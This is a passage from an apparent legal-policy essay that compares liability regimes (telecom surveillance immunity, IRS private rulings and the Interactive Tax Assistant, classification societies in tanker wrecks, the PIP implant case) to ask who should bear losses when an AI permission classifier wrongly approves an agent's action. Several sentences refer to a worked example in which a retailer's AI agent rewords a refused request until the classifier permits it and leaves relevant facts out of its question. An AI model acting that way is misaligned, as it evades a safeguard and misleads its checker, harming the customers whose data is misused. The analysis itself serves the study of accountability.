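The Intelligence Committee's main argument was that intelligence agencies depend on private networks, and that companies that faced ruinous suits for helping might insist on litigation before they helped again. The committee considered the resulting delay an unacceptable danger. Eight Republican senators made a related point in the Senate Judiciary Committee's report of the same name (2008), invoking an old rule that protects citizens who help law enforcement in good faith.

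This argument has some merit. A phone company can't assess a terrorist threat or read secret legal opinions. The Intelligence Committee's chairman, John Rockefeller, noted that the administration had hidden its internal legal disputes from the companies. If every firm had to repeat the Attorney General's analysis before acting, his assurance would be of little use.

But a company can check whether it has received the right kind of assurance without second-guessing the reasoning behind it. The statutory certification existed to let companies do this. The Intelligence Committee itself wrote that companies had an unparalleled ability to insist on proper documents, because the government needed their networks. Senator Russell Feingold argued that existing immunity already protected any company that insisted on them.

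The predicted loss of cooperation is also hard to find in the record. The committee described a fear that companies might refuse to help, but it cited no refusal. Patrick Leahy, the Judiciary Committee's chairman, pointed out that the bill would still compel companies to cooperate with lawful requests. He added that the companies were financially healthy despite the suits and that enforceable judgments were years away. The argument for immunity is stronger for voluntary help, which the law can't compel, and for companies that couldn't use their existing defences because of the state secrets privilege. A House proposal, which the Congressional Research Service compared with the Senate's, would have addressed the privilege problem more narrowly by letting a court hear the secret evidence under safeguards.

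### Whether immunity made the government careless

Leahy objected to immunity because companies act as gatekeepers, and excusing them for accepting one improper request gives them less reason to question the next. Jim Dempsey of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told the Judiciary Committee that companies would have to guess in the next crisis whether Congress would forgive them again.

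The government risked little by giving a mistaken assurance. It resembled the immune provider in the worked example, except that it gained surveillance from each approval instead of a fee. It renewed the program for more than five years and moved it under the FISA court only in January 2007, after the press had exposed it and customers had sued. This sequence fits the idea that a provider becomes more careful when someone can hold it to account, but it doesn't show whether the suits, the publicity or pressure from Congress caused the change.

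Congress granted the immunity in 2008, after officials had sent the letters, so it can't explain why they sent them. Its effect on future incentives depends on whether companies and officials now expect Congress to grant immunity again. The Intelligence Committee tried to discourage that expectation by calling its response to the program "one-time" and by requiring proper statutory documents for future help. Because dealings between companies and intelligence agencies are secret, outsiders have little way to tell whether this worked.

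### The proposal to make the government pay

Senator Arlen Specter proposed an alternative bill that would have replaced the companies as defendants with the government, which had given the assurance and would have paid any damages. The FISA court would first have had to find that the written request met the existing statutory standard or that the company had reasonably believed its help was lawful. A company would have stayed liable for anything it did beyond the written request. Companies that left the case would still have had to answer the customers' requests for evidence.

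This combined a reliance defence for the company with liability for the government. Congress had done something similar before, when it made the government the defendant in place of manufacturers in suits over the 1976 swine flu vaccine, and in place of contractors in suits over radiation from atomic weapons tests.

The Judiciary Committee rejected Specter's bill by 13 votes to 5 in December 2007 (Congressional Research Service, 2007). Bond and his colleagues had already argued against having the government cover the companies' costs. They said that suits would still damage the companies' reputations and risk exposing secrets, and that taxpayers shouldn't have to finance the litigation. The bill might have achieved less than its supporters hoped, because the government could still have invoked the state secrets privilege.

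Still, the bill was fairer. A company that relied on the country's chief law officer has a reasonable claim not to be ruined for it. But the customers have a stronger claim, because they didn't request the assurance, couldn't read it and couldn't switch companies to avoid a program they didn't know about. Immunity protects the company by taking away the customers' claim, even though any mistake was the government's. If the government pays, taxpayers share the cost, including people whose calls nobody intercepted. That seems fairer than leaving it with those harmed, although officials who don't pay from their own pockets may feel little pressure to be careful.

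### When officials mislead a defendant

US criminal law has a narrower rule for people whom officials mislead about what is lawful. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), a state commission told witnesses that they could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. But Ohio law had removed that right by granting them immunity from prosecution, and the state convicted them for refusing. The Supreme Court overturned the convictions of witnesses who had relied on the commission's assurances. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), the police allowed a civil rights leader to hold a protest across the street from a courthouse, and Louisiana then convicted him of demonstrating near it. The Court overturned that conviction too.

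The same principle can protect a company. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the government prosecuted a firm for discharging waste into a river without a permit. The Army Corps of Engineers administered the law, and its regulations had long said that the law covered only waste that obstructed navigation. The Supreme Court ruled that the firm must be allowed to show that these regulations had misled it.

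In these cases the government loses a conviction or has to meet a new defence because of its own bad advice, but nobody else loses a claim for damages. People living downstream could still sue the chemical company if the waste harmed them, just as someone who relied on bad official tax advice may escape a penalty but still owe the tax. The 2008 law, by contrast, excused companies from compensating their customers, so the cost of a mistaken assurance fell on people who had neither given nor received it.

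### Why the European court refused to cancel a fine

The EU's Court of Justice was much stricter in *Schenker* (C-681/11, 2013). Austrian freight companies had agreed on prices for years. An Austrian court had classed their arrangement as a minor cartel, which Austrian law allowed, and a law firm had advised them it was lawful. When the authorities later sought fines under EU competition law, the companies argued that they had made an honest mistake.

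The Court of Justice held that neither the lawyer's advice nor a national authority's decision could free a company from a fine. A company that must have known its conduct restricted competition could be at fault even if it misunderstood the law. It could rely on an official assurance only if the assurance was precise and came from an authority with the power to give it. National competition authorities had no power to declare that an agreement complied with the EU's ban on cartels, and neither did private lawyers. The court allowed national authorities to waive a fine in exceptional cases, such as when a company had cooperated under a leniency program.

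A company chooses its lawyer and decides what to tell them, so a rule that cancelled fines based on a legal opinion would reward it for finding a lenient lawyer and leaving out awkward facts. The ruling may still seem harsh on a company that sought advice and followed it.

A private classifier that approves the retailer's use of a customer list is more like the lawyer in *Schenker* than the police in *Cox*. The retailer chooses the classifier, the retailer's agent writes the question, and the provider has no authority to decide what the law permits. The classifier's approval is therefore a weak reason to cancel a fine, and a weaker one to cancel the customers' claims.

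## Advance tax rulings and automated tax answers

The national authorities in *Schenker* had no power to promise a company that its conduct was lawful. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, can make a binding promise about tax, but only through a formal procedure that few people use. Far more people use a free online tool whose answers don't bind the IRS. Someone who wants to know whether the cost of a business degree will reduce their tax could use either, but the two differ in what the person must disclose and who pays if the answer is wrong.

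### What a private ruling requires

A private letter ruling is a written statement in which the IRS's national office applies tax law to one taxpayer's facts. The taxpayer must identify itself, describe the transaction and argue for the treatment it wants. It can generally rely on a favourable ruling if it disclosed the relevant facts accurately and completely and then carried out the transaction as described (Cauble 2025, *Exceptional Cases*).

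A taxpayer that leaves out a relevant fact loses this protection, whether the omission was innocent or deliberate, so the IRS doesn't have to prove what the taxpayer was thinking. The same rule would suit AI agents, because anyone with the record can check whether the retailer's agent left the phone numbers out of its question, even if nobody can establish why.

The taxpayer also has to ask before it acts. If it asks after completing the transaction, the IRS may later revoke the ruling retroactively, which makes sense because the taxpayer didn't rely on the ruling when it acted. The taxpayer then generally owes the tax and interest, though the ruling can still protect it from penalties. But if the IRS wrongly approves a planned transaction and the taxpayer meets the conditions, the taxpayer generally keeps the saving and the government loses the revenue.

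Givati (2009), in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty*, reports that the IRS charged nothing for a ruling until 1987, but the standard fee had reached $10,000 by 2007. People on lower incomes paid much less. Rulings rarely took less than 90 days, and complicated ones could take up to a year. However, where possible, an official would tell the taxpayer the likely outcome within 21 days.

A taxpayer that expects an unfavorable ruling can withdraw its request, but the national office then tells the officials who examine the taxpayer's return how it had planned to rule. This disclosure addresses a problem from the worked example, in which an agent rewords a refused request until the classifier permits it, but it also makes a first request riskier.

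### How few taxpayers ask

By 2005, 28 of the 30 countries in a survey of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, offered advance rulings, and tax scholars had called them indispensable. Yet Givati counted only 1,436 private letter rulings in the United States in 2007, down from 5,782 in 1981. Between 2002 and 2006, the IRS received an average of 1,652 requests a year for these rulings, and taxpayers withdrew about one in five. In 2007, taxpayers filed 30,869 cases in court and 79,479 appeals within the IRS. These figures predate the online tool, so it can't explain the low use of rulings.

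The fee explains only part of this. Rulings were already uncommon when they were free, and their number stayed roughly level from 1993 to 2006 while the fee rose. The comparison with lawsuits and appeals is weaker evidence, because many tax disputes involve questions of fact that an advance ruling wouldn't settle, such as whether someone incurred an expense. Givati's account of taxpayers' incentives is also better at explaining why requests were rare than why rulings fell by three quarters.

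### Why a taxpayer might prefer not to ask

The most important of Givati's five reasons is that an official is certain to examine the position of a taxpayer who requests a ruling. A taxpayer who adopts the favourable reading of an unclear rule without asking will probably never have to defend it, since the IRS audited 1.03 per cent of individual tax returns and 1.24 per cent of corporate returns in 2007.

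Suppose the favourable reading would save a taxpayer $10,000 in tax and has an even chance of being right. If the taxpayer asks for a ruling, it will lose the saving half the time, at an expected cost of $5,000. If it doesn't ask, and faces a 1 per cent chance of an audit that would always find the issue, its expected cost is only $50 in tax, or $60 with a 20 per cent penalty.

More generally, let T be the tax in dispute, P the penalty and a the chance of an audit. Silence costs as much as asking only when a × (T + P) = T, which means that

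P = T × (1/a – 1).

With a 1 per cent chance of audit, the penalty would have to be 99 times the tax. With a 20 per cent penalty, the chance of audit would have to be about 83 per cent. A promise of protection therefore does little to encourage requests when taxpayers who don't ask are so unlikely to be audited. The same would be true of an AI operator if nobody investigated its unchecked actions.

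Large companies face much more frequent audits. In 2004 the IRS audited every large corporation in several industries. But an auditor may miss a doubtful item in a long return, whereas a company that requests a ruling points it out. This is Givati's second reason, and it means that a company may not request a ruling even if it is certain to be audited.

The third reason is that the national office has more expertise than the local offices that conduct audits. A taxpayer can keep the benefit of a mistake in its favour and appeal a mistake against it, so it gains from dealing with less expert officials, who make more mistakes of both kinds. An operator that can choose between classifiers may likewise prefer the less accurate one if it can contest wrongful refusals and profit from false permissions.

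Fourth, a generous ruling may cost the IRS more than a generous audit decision. The IRS has published rulings since 1977, with the taxpayers' identities removed, while audit decisions stay private. Nobody may legally use the rulings as precedents, but lawyers and courts often cite them anyway, and the IRS has a duty to treat similar taxpayers consistently. If a favourable reading would reduce future revenue, the IRS therefore has more reason to reject it in a ruling than in an audit.

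The last reason is that a taxpayer can sometimes do better by acting first. In Givati's example, a deal earns $100,000 before tax, and the tax is either $20,000 or $80,000. There is an 80 per cent chance that a court would choose the higher figure, so the expected tax is $68,000 and the expected profit $32,000. The taxpayer could instead choose another deal that earns $40,000 after tax.

If the taxpayer asks first and the IRS rules that it would owe $80,000, the taxpayer takes the other deal and the IRS never has to defend its view in court. If the taxpayer goes ahead without asking, it can no longer switch deals. It will then contest an $80,000 bill, because going to court leaves it with $32,000 on average, while paying leaves it with $20,000. The IRS may prefer to accept $20,000 if it fears that losing the case would help other taxpayers. This reason for not asking first applies only when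 the IRS is reluctant to go to court, so it is narrower than the low audit rate.

### When asking is worthwhile

Givati gives two reasons to ask for an advance ruling. The first is that a taxpayer that waits for a ruling avoids any risk of a penalty, though he thinks this risk is small when the law is unclear. A taxpayer is protected from a negligence penalty if its position has a "reasonable basis", which is possible even when the position's chance of succeeding is well below 50%. It can also often defend itself by showing that it relied on an accountant or lawyer, so a private adviser offers some of the same protection without alerting the IRS.

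The other reason is that a request can put pressure on the IRS, because the taxpayer can still abandon the deal. Suppose the alternative deal in Givati's example would produce only $10,000 in tax. The IRS then has a reason to rule favourably on the original deal, because it would collect $20,000, compared with only $10,000 if it ruled unfavourably and the taxpayer switched.

When an approval leads to a deal that produces more tax, the IRS shares in the benefit. Otherwise, it has the same reason to be strict as the fully liable provider on a flat fee in the worked example.

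Some taxpayers do ask for a ruling, because they want protection from a very expensive mistake. If a company splits off part of its business and the split doesn't qualify for tax-free treatment, the company and its shareholders may owe tax, and the shareholders may sue the managers. In 2007 the IRS issued 123 rulings on tax-free splits and on transactions by private foundations.

### How the online tool answers

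The IRS opened the Interactive Tax Assistant to the public in 2010. Blank and Osofsky, in *Automated Agencies*, describe how a user chooses a topic, answers preset questions, with each reply determining the next question, and reaches a page headed "Answers". Unlike a taxpayer asking for a ruling, the user can't describe the situation in their own words. In January 2021 the tool covered 55 topics, and officials said it received more than 2.5 million visits in a typical year. It often gives correct answers to simple questions, such as when a tax return is due.

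Whether the cost of an MBA is deductible is a harder question. In Blank and Osofsky's example, a car salesman wants an MBA so that he can become a manager. He answers a few questions, including whether his job requires the degree, and the tool responds that he can deduct the cost from his taxable income. The questions don't cover his reasons in any detail. The confident answer hides the fact that the IRS has often challenged such deductions, and that courts have decided some cases for the taxpayer and others for the IRS.

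A later version of the example, which Cauble takes from Blank and Osofsky's 2025 book, contains a clearer mistake. A recent graduate has just started a job at a large company. The tool asks whether the cost relates to a business or job that was "already established" when the studies began. The graduate says yes, and the tool's answer suggests that the cost is deductible. The answer mentions only later that employees can no longer deduct educational expenses, so the graduate gets no deduction.

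Cauble points out that "already established" looks like an everyday phrase but raises a difficult legal question. The tool leaves that question to a user who came to it for help with the law. The graduate could therefore get a misleading result even after answering every question honestly and concealing nothing. A permission check would have the same weakness if it asked the retailer's agent whether the supplier's customers had "consented", since the answer depends on the law that the check is supposed to apply.

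The tool can also cause people to pay too much. In another example, a student with a swimming scholarship has to stay fit and eligible to compete. She tells the tool that the whole scholarship is payment for required services, and it answers that the money is taxable, although the law may let her exclude it. If she discovers the error after the deadline for correcting her return, she can't use the tool's answer to get more time. The error is similar to a wrongful refusal, and she may never discover it.

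### The tax, the interest and the penalty

Suppose the graduate deducts the $20,000 cost of the degree, saving $4,400 in tax, and the IRS finds the mistake. The IRS can demand the $4,400, perhaps $600 in interest after two years, and a 20 per cent penalty of $880.

| Source of the mistaken answer | Tax | Interest | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling on a planned transaction, with its conditions met | Generally nothing extra | Generally none | Generally none |
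| Ruling on a completed transaction, later revoked | Owed | Generally owed | Generally none if the taxpayer disclosed the facts |
| Online tool | Owed | Owed | Possible, depending on the taxpayer's conduct |

The graduate owes the tax because an informal answer can't change what the law requires. Courts have long held that IRS publications don't bind the government, and Blank and Osofsky conclude that the online tool doesn't either. The graduate also owes interest for having had the use of the government's money for two years. A taxpayer can owe both without having done anything wrong.

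The penalty does imply this, so reliance on the tool should matter most there. But to claim a reasonable basis, a taxpayer has to rely on a source on an official list, which doesn't include the tool. Another defence covers taxpayers who acted with reasonable cause and in good faith. Cauble thinks reliance on the tool can help establish this defence but isn't enough on its own. In *Sadberry v. Commissioner* (2004), the Tax Court rejected the defence of a lawyer who said he had relied on the instructions for a tax form, because someone with his training should have sought professional advice.

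A separate provision, section 6404(f) of the tax code, cancels a penalty automatically if wrong written advice from the IRS caused the mistake. The taxpayer must have requested the advice in writing, given adequate and accurate information, and relied on the answer. Cauble notes in *Disclaimers* that the tool displays a sentence saying its answers don't count as such advice. The sentence cites the section by number without explaining it, so few users are likely to understand what protection they lack.

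Taxpayers who blame commercial tax software have faced a similar test. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the Tax Court upheld a penalty against one such taxpayer, reasoning that tax software is only as good as the information its user enters. In *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), the court cancelled the penalty for a man who had made a single data-entry mistake while trying to report an unfamiliar kind of income. The outcomes depended on how careful each taxpayer had been, and that care affected only the penalty, not the tax owed.

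Even if the graduate escapes the penalty, they still owe $5,000. Whether the wrong answer caused a loss depends on when they asked. If they had already paid for the degree, most of the bill is tax they owed anyway, though an unexpected bill can still cause hardship. If they asked before enrolling and enrolled because of the deduction, they have also spent $20,000 on a degree they might otherwise have gone without, and waiving the penalty does not make up for that larger loss.

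### What people think the answer means

Officials and users have very different ideas of what automated guidance does. Blank and Osofsky interviewed officials at several federal agencies that use it. Some thought the public didn't really rely on it, despite millions of queries. One official insisted that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate", apparently because the agency had approved every answer, but an approved answer can still be wrong for the person who receives it.

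Cauble (2026), in *Non-Experts’ Impressions of Informal Tax Guidance*, surveyed 2,191 US adults. Each read about a taxpayer with a question and then saw an IRS publication, the tool's answer or an invented conversation with the IRS helpline. Depending on the group, 29 to 95 per cent understood the guidance in a way that conflicted, or might conflict, with the law. Of these people, 53 to 75 per cent were very or extremely confident, compared with 53 to 76 per cent of those who were probably right, so confidence was little help in telling who had misunderstood.

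Many respondents also expected protection if the tool was wrong. In two scenarios where its answer was too generous, 36 and 49 per cent thought the taxpayer wouldn't owe a penalty. Some of those predictions might be right, since the defence against a penalty depends on the facts. But in two scenarios where the answer was too strict, 56 and 48 per cent expected the IRS to give the taxpayer more time to correct the return, which it wouldn't do.

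The cases were hypothetical, and people may be more careful with their own taxes. Still, the results make it hard to justify holding users responsible for mistakes because they know they are taking a risk. One respondent asked, "If they’re not responsible for the advice they provide what’s the point?" Cauble replies that the guidance may still help people reach the right answer more often than they would without it. That is a good reason to keep the tool, but it does little to justify penalising someone who followed it honestly.

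### Whether an automated answer should bind the IRS

Blank and Osofsky propose that if an agency gives everyone the same statement, people who reasonably rely on it could hold the agency to that statement. If the answer depends on what the user enters, as it does with the tax tool, their proposal wouldn't bind the agency, but the user could still cite the answer as a defence against penalties.

They fear that binding answers would invite abuse. A taxpayer could tell the tool about buying equipment, ignore the requirement that the equipment be for a business, and obtain a promise of a deduction. They also point out that the answer can be no better than the information the user provides.

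Cauble questions whether the tool belongs in the second category. The IRS wrote every question and every possible reply, so it can foresee the answer that each combination produces. The tool is therefore closer to a long publication that shows each reader only one page. The IRS couldn't predict the answers of a system built on generative AI, which is why agencies have avoided using such systems for legal guidance.

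Cauble nevertheless thinks it is probably untenable to let taxpayers keep deductions the law doesn't allow, though she finds it unsatisfying to leave honest users without a remedy. Her argument about foreseeability is a better reason to excuse the penalty than to cancel the tax. The IRS may be responsible for a badly designed question, but that doesn't justify taxing one graduate less than another who earned the same and never used the tool.

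A penalty defence also needs evidence. Blank and Osofsky propose that agencies let users download a record of their questions and answers, date their guidance, and keep a public archive of changes to it. They also want agencies to publish the full set of questions and answers behind each tool so outsiders can check for mistakes. The tax tool offered no downloadable record until June 2022, when a federal advisory body adopted a recommendation to provide one.

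Unlike a request for a ruling, a record that the user keeps doesn't alert the IRS. The user can produce it if audited and otherwise remain anonymous. Blank and Osofsky suggest that agencies could require a name and date of birth to download the record, which would make it harder to fake but might discourage some of the people it is meant to protect.

### Honest requests and frequent requests

The ruling procedure encourages honesty because a taxpayer that omits a fact gets nothing useful for its fee. But disclosing all the facts also invites the scrutiny that taxpayers want to avoid. The online tool doesn't ask for a name, so using it doesn't make an audit more likely. It gets far more visits than there are rulings, but anonymity may not be the only reason, since the tool is also free and immediate, and many users only want to know something simple like a deadline.

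One benefit of the lack of protection is that users have little to gain from lying to the tool, because a false "yes" doesn't reduce the tax they owe. The same was true in the worked example of a retailer that is strictly liable and uses the classifier only for information. If the tool's answers became binding, users could profit by trying different replies until they got the answer they wanted, and the IRS would need to know who they were and what they had entered.

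Protecting the graduate only from penalties is a reasonable compromise. It gives the graduate a reason to ask and keep an honest record, but still having to pay the $4,400 makes lying not worthwhile if an audit is likely.

### Why the treasury is an unusual victim

The graduate keeps the $4,400 at the treasury's expense unless the IRS audits the return, in which case the graduate pays. Who bears the cost of the tool's mistake therefore depends largely on whether the IRS happens to audit, and the odds of an audit are not the same for all taxpayers. Cauble cites a study estimating that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

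The treasury's loss is also easier to repair than most. The government can collect unpaid tax later with interest and spread any remaining loss across the whole country. The people on the retailer's customer list can't get their phone numbers back from scammers, and each may lose much of their savings.

More importantly, when the IRS honours a mistaken ruling, the government gives up its own claim to the tax, whereas the claims against the retailer belong to the customers on the list. To treat the retailer as the IRS treats a taxpayer with a valid ruling, the law would have to free the retailer from the loss and make the provider compensate the customers.

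## Certifiers sued by strangers: oil tankers and breast implants

It is hard to make a provider compensate people it never dealt with, especially when someone else paid for its verdict. Courts have faced this problem with the societies that certify ships and with TÜV Rheinland, a German firm that approved the quality system of a company making breast implants. The ship cases depended on how careless a certifier has to be before strangers can sue it. The implant case also involved fraud, because the company had hidden from TÜV what it put in its products.

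### What a classification society does

A classification society writes technical rules for hulls and machinery and sends surveyors to check that ships meet them. They inspect each ship during construction, about once a year afterwards, and more thoroughly every five years. A ship that passes is "in class". If a surveyor finds damage, the society can set a deadline for repairs and withdraw the ship's class if the owner doesn't make them in time.

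The shipowner chooses and pays the classification society, but other people rely on its certificate. Insurers rarely cover a ship without a valid one, and banks and oil companies ask for it too. None of them can easily check inside a loaded tank for rust. Many governments also authorise societies to issue the safety certificates that treaties require. Ports check those certificates but inspect only some of the ships that call.

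A classification society has a commercial reason to be lenient, as does the provider paid per approval in the worked example. A shipowner who dislikes the society's demands can move to a rival. But the society also has a reason to be careful, because owners would stop paying for its certificates if insurers stopped trusting them.

### The Nicholas H: nothing from the society

The *Nicholas H* was carrying ore to Italy in 1986 when its crew found cracks in the hull, and it anchored off San Juan, Puerto Rico. A surveyor from the ship's classification society, Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK), recommended permanent repairs before it sailed. Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1994) notes that local yards could have made them. But the owners chose temporary repairs, and the surveyor then recommended that the ship be allowed to proceed. It sank on 9 March.

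The cargo was worth $6 million. Under the rules for contracts to carry goods by sea, the shipowner owed only $500,000, which it paid. The cargo's owner, Marc Rich, sued NKK for the other $5.5 million, according to i-law, a maritime law service. Both sides asked the courts to decide only whether NKK would owe anything if the surveyor had been careless, so no court ruled on whether he had been.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 1995 that NKK owed the cargo owner no duty of care. Magrath (1995), in *Ship surveyor not liable to cargo owner*, reported that Lord Lloyd dissented. The majority thought NKK's part in the loss was indirect, and the summary in *Marc Rich and Co Ag and Others v Bishop Rock Marine Co* adds that the cargo owner had no contact with NKK. The cargo owner had relied on the shipowner to keep the ship seaworthy, and nobody suggested that it knew about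 the survey.

Lord Steyn, who wrote for the majority, also worried about how liability would affect the shipping business. The carriage rules divide losses between shipowners and cargo owners, who insure themselves accordingly, and a claim against the society would upset that division. Societies would need insurance of their own and would pass the cost to shipowners. They might also become reluctant to survey damaged ships, the ones that most need surveying. Lord Lloyd thought the case was much simpler, because the surveyor could have kept the ship in port and the cargo on board was lost when she sank.

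The majority's best argument depends on the victim being Marc Rich, a commodity trader that had shipped its ore on known terms and could insure it. The people on the retailer's customer list agreed to no such terms and have no cargo insurance. The fact that they had never heard of the classifier is also a poor reason to deny them a claim, since they couldn't protect themselves against errors in a check they didn't know about.

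The surveyor's change of mind is also troubling. An owner who persuades a surveyor to soften a strict verdict is acting much like an agent that rewords a refused request.

### The Erika: a society that paid

The tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and polluted a long stretch of the French coast. The ship was 24 years old and badly corroded. According to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, a Maltese company owned it, a Bahamian company managed it commercially, and a third firm, Panship, handled its maintenance and obtained its certificates. Its classification society was RINA, of Italy.

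Experts told the French courts that RINA should have detected the corrosion in its 1999 surveys. The courts convicted RINA of pollution. They also convicted Total, the oil company that had chartered the ship, and the men who ran Panship and the company that owned the ship. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, upheld the convictions in September 2012.

Victims who joined the prosecution obtained €203.8 million. IOPC Funds (2019), the international bodies that compensate victims of tanker spills, break this down into €165.4 million for material damage, €34.1 million for moral damage (such as harm to a town's reputation) and €4.3 million for damage to nature. ITIC, an insurer of shipping professionals, reports that RINA paid €35.8 million of the €203.8 million and estimates the total damage from the spill at about €500 million. On these figures, RINA bore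 about 7 per cent of the total loss.

Ordinary carelessness might not have been enough to make RINA liable, although ITIC describes its fault as negligent certification. The treaty on oil pollution bars claims against people who perform services for a ship unless they caused the damage intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that it would probably result. The Cour de cassation treated RINA as one of these people but found that it had been reckless, so it lost the protection.

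The other payers never got a ruling on how much RINA owed them. In 2011 RINA settled with Total, the oil-spill fund and the shipowner's insurer, and all four gave up their claims against one another.

### The Prestige: Spain's failed claim

In November 2002 the tanker *Prestige* broke up off Galicia in north-west Spain and released about 63,200 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, which also reached France and Portugal. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) had certified the ship. Spain sued ABS in New York for $1 billion, arguing that its surveyors had missed corrosion and worn-out steel.

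A federal appeals court rejected Spain's claim against ABS in August 2012. gCaptain's *ABS Cleared in ‘Prestige’ Liability Suit* reproduces a passage in which the judges declined to decide whether a classification society can ever owe a duty to a stranger such as Spain. They assumed that ABS did, but found too little evidence that it had recklessly breached that duty and so caused the wreck. Spain had pointed to a fax in which the ship's master warned ABS about structural problems. Block (2012), a lawyer, explains that ignoring such a fax would be negligent at most.

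France sued ABS in its own courts in 2010 for €67.5 million in clean-up costs, and the oil-spill fund followed in 2012. ABS argued that it shared the legal immunity of the Bahamas, whose flag the *Prestige* flew. In 2019 the Cour de cassation rejected this defence, holding that a classification society may share a state's immunity when it issues certificates on that state's behalf, but not when it classes a ship for the owner. The distinction would suit AI classifiers too, because a firm that sells verdicts to operators isn't exercising public authority.

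A court in Bordeaux nevertheless dismissed both suits in February 2025 because they were filed too late. It applied the oil-pollution treaty's limit of six years after the spill, but the fund argues that French law allows ten. France and the fund have appealed, according to IOPC Funds' *Siniestros que afectan a los FIDAC* (2025). The French courts have not yet considered whether ABS was careless, more than twenty years after the spill.

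Spain's courts put the losses at €1,439 million and held the shipowner's insurer, the London P&I Club, liable for up to $1 billion. But the insurance contract required arbitration in London and let the insurer refuse to pay until the shipowner had paid the victims. In 2026 the UK Supreme Court upheld arbitration awards requiring Spain and France to reimburse the insurer for whatever it has to pay under the Spanish judgment, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Full Steam Ahead* (2026) explains. The policy is therefore unlikely to leave either state better off.

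| Ship | Loss | Paid by the society | Other payers | Why the society did or didn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nicholas H* | $6 million | Nothing | Shipowner, $500,000 | It owed the cargo owner no duty of care |
| *Erika* | About €500 million | €35.8 million | Total, the insurer and the fund, among others | The French courts found it reckless |
| *Prestige* | €1,439 million | Nothing | Insurer and fund, about €171 million | Spain couldn't show it was reckless |

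RINA and ABS faced similar accusations over similar ships, so their cases ended differently largely because of where the victims sued and what they could prove. This gives classification societies a very uncertain incentive to survey old tankers carefully.

### How the oil treaties pay without blaming the certifier

Most victims of a tanker spill don't need to sue the society, because treaties provide money from other sources in layers.

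The shipowner pays first, and it owes compensation whether or not anyone was careless, with a few exceptions such as war. In return, the treaty limits what the owner owes, unless it caused the damage itself, intentionally or recklessly. The treaty also directs claims to the owner by barring most claims against its crew, its pilot and others who serve the ship, so a victim doesn't have to work out whether the welder, the captain or the manager made the mistake.

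A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have insurance up to the owner's liability limit, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. They can therefore be compensated even if the owner's only asset was the ship that sank.

If the damage exceeds the limit, or the owner and insurer can't pay or don't have to, victims can claim compensation from the 1992 Fund. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year finance the fund in proportion to the amount they receive. Some countries also belong to a Supplementary Fund, which provides further compensation. According to IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the 1992 Fund has 123 member states and the Supplementary Fund has 34.

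The treaties state their limits in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), a unit based on several currencies and worth roughly $1.35.

| Layer | Who finances it | Most that victims can receive in total |
|---|---|---|
| Shipowner | Owner and its insurer | 4.51 million SDR for a small tanker, rising to 89.77 million for the largest |
| 1992 Fund | Oil receivers | 203 million SDR, about $275 million |
| Supplementary Fund | Oil receivers in its member states | 750 million SDR, about $1 billion |

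Each figure includes the layers above it. For a tanker over 5,000 tons, the shipowner's limit rises by 631 SDR for each extra ton, up to the maximum. The *Prestige* measured 42,820 tons, so its owner's limit today would be about 28 million SDR, or $38 million.

These sums were smaller in 2002. The combined limit for the shipowner and the fund was 135 million SDR (€171.5 million), less than an eighth of the losses that the Spanish courts later established. About €554 million of those losses were for moral damage and harm to nature, which the fund doesn't cover. The remaining €885 million was still five times the limit, and the fund set payments at 15.22 per cent of each established claim.

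At the same exchange rate, today's 1992 Fund limit would be worth about €258 million, or 29 per cent of the €885 million. The Supplementary Fund, which Spain has since joined, would raise the limit to about €950 million, narrowly covering the full amount. A similar spill off one of the 89 countries that belong only to the 1992 Fund would still leave most of the victims' losses uncompensated.

The funds are most useful when there is nobody to sue. The barge *Gulfstream* capsized off Tobago in February 2024 with no insurer and, partly because of false documents, no identifiable owner. The tug that had been towing it was later arrested in Angola but escaped. The 1992 Fund had nevertheless paid about 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars ($6.5 million) by the end of 2025.

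The fund also helps people with small claims. After the tanker *Princess Empress* sank in the Philippines in 2023, the fund and the ship's insurer opened a joint claims office. By March 2025 the office had settled 32,360 claims and paid about 1 billion pesos to people who fish or trade fish, according to Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds* (2025). The average was roughly $540 per claim, far too little to justify a lawsuit.

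But the funds do little to make societies more accurate. An oil company pays by the tonne, whatever the tanker's condition, so the levy gives the society that certified the ship no reason to be more careful. Only a claim by the fund against a careless society could do so. The fund gave up its claims against RINA in the *Erika* settlement, and a court has dismissed its suit against ABS. It also had to drop the part of that suit concerning payments in Spain, because Spain had already lost in New York, which leaves about €14 million in dispute. A fund for AI agents with a flat levy would have the same weakness, as in the worked example, unless it sued careless providers in time.

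### How PIP deceived its certifier

The surveyors in the tanker cases may have missed defects they could have seen, whereas the implant manufacturer deliberately misled its certifier about what it was inspecting.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that made silicone breast implants. European law required it to hire a "notified body", a private firm that a government has authorised to check makers of medical devices. The maker chooses and pays the notified body. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, which examined the design documents but did not certify each implant. TÜV also approved PIP's quality system, the procedures meant to ensure that every implant matched the approved design.

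PIP filled many implants with a cheaper industrial silicone that nobody had approved for medical use. TÜV visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, so PIP had time to remove the evidence. The founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted to police that he had told employees to hide the truth from TÜV. French health inspectors discovered the silicone in March 2010, and PIP soon went into liquidation. By then, surgeons had given its implants to about 300,000 women worldwide, and possibly more. The implants ruptured more often than others, and the French government advised women to have them removed.

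A French criminal court sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013, but the company had no money to pay claims. PIP had liability insurance with Allianz, but the policy covered only harm that occurred in France. A German patient argued that this limit discriminated against women elsewhere. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice rejected her argument, because EU law at the time didn't regulate manufacturers' insurance for such devices. Tanker owners, by contrast, must carry insurance that pays for spills in any country that has joined the treaty.

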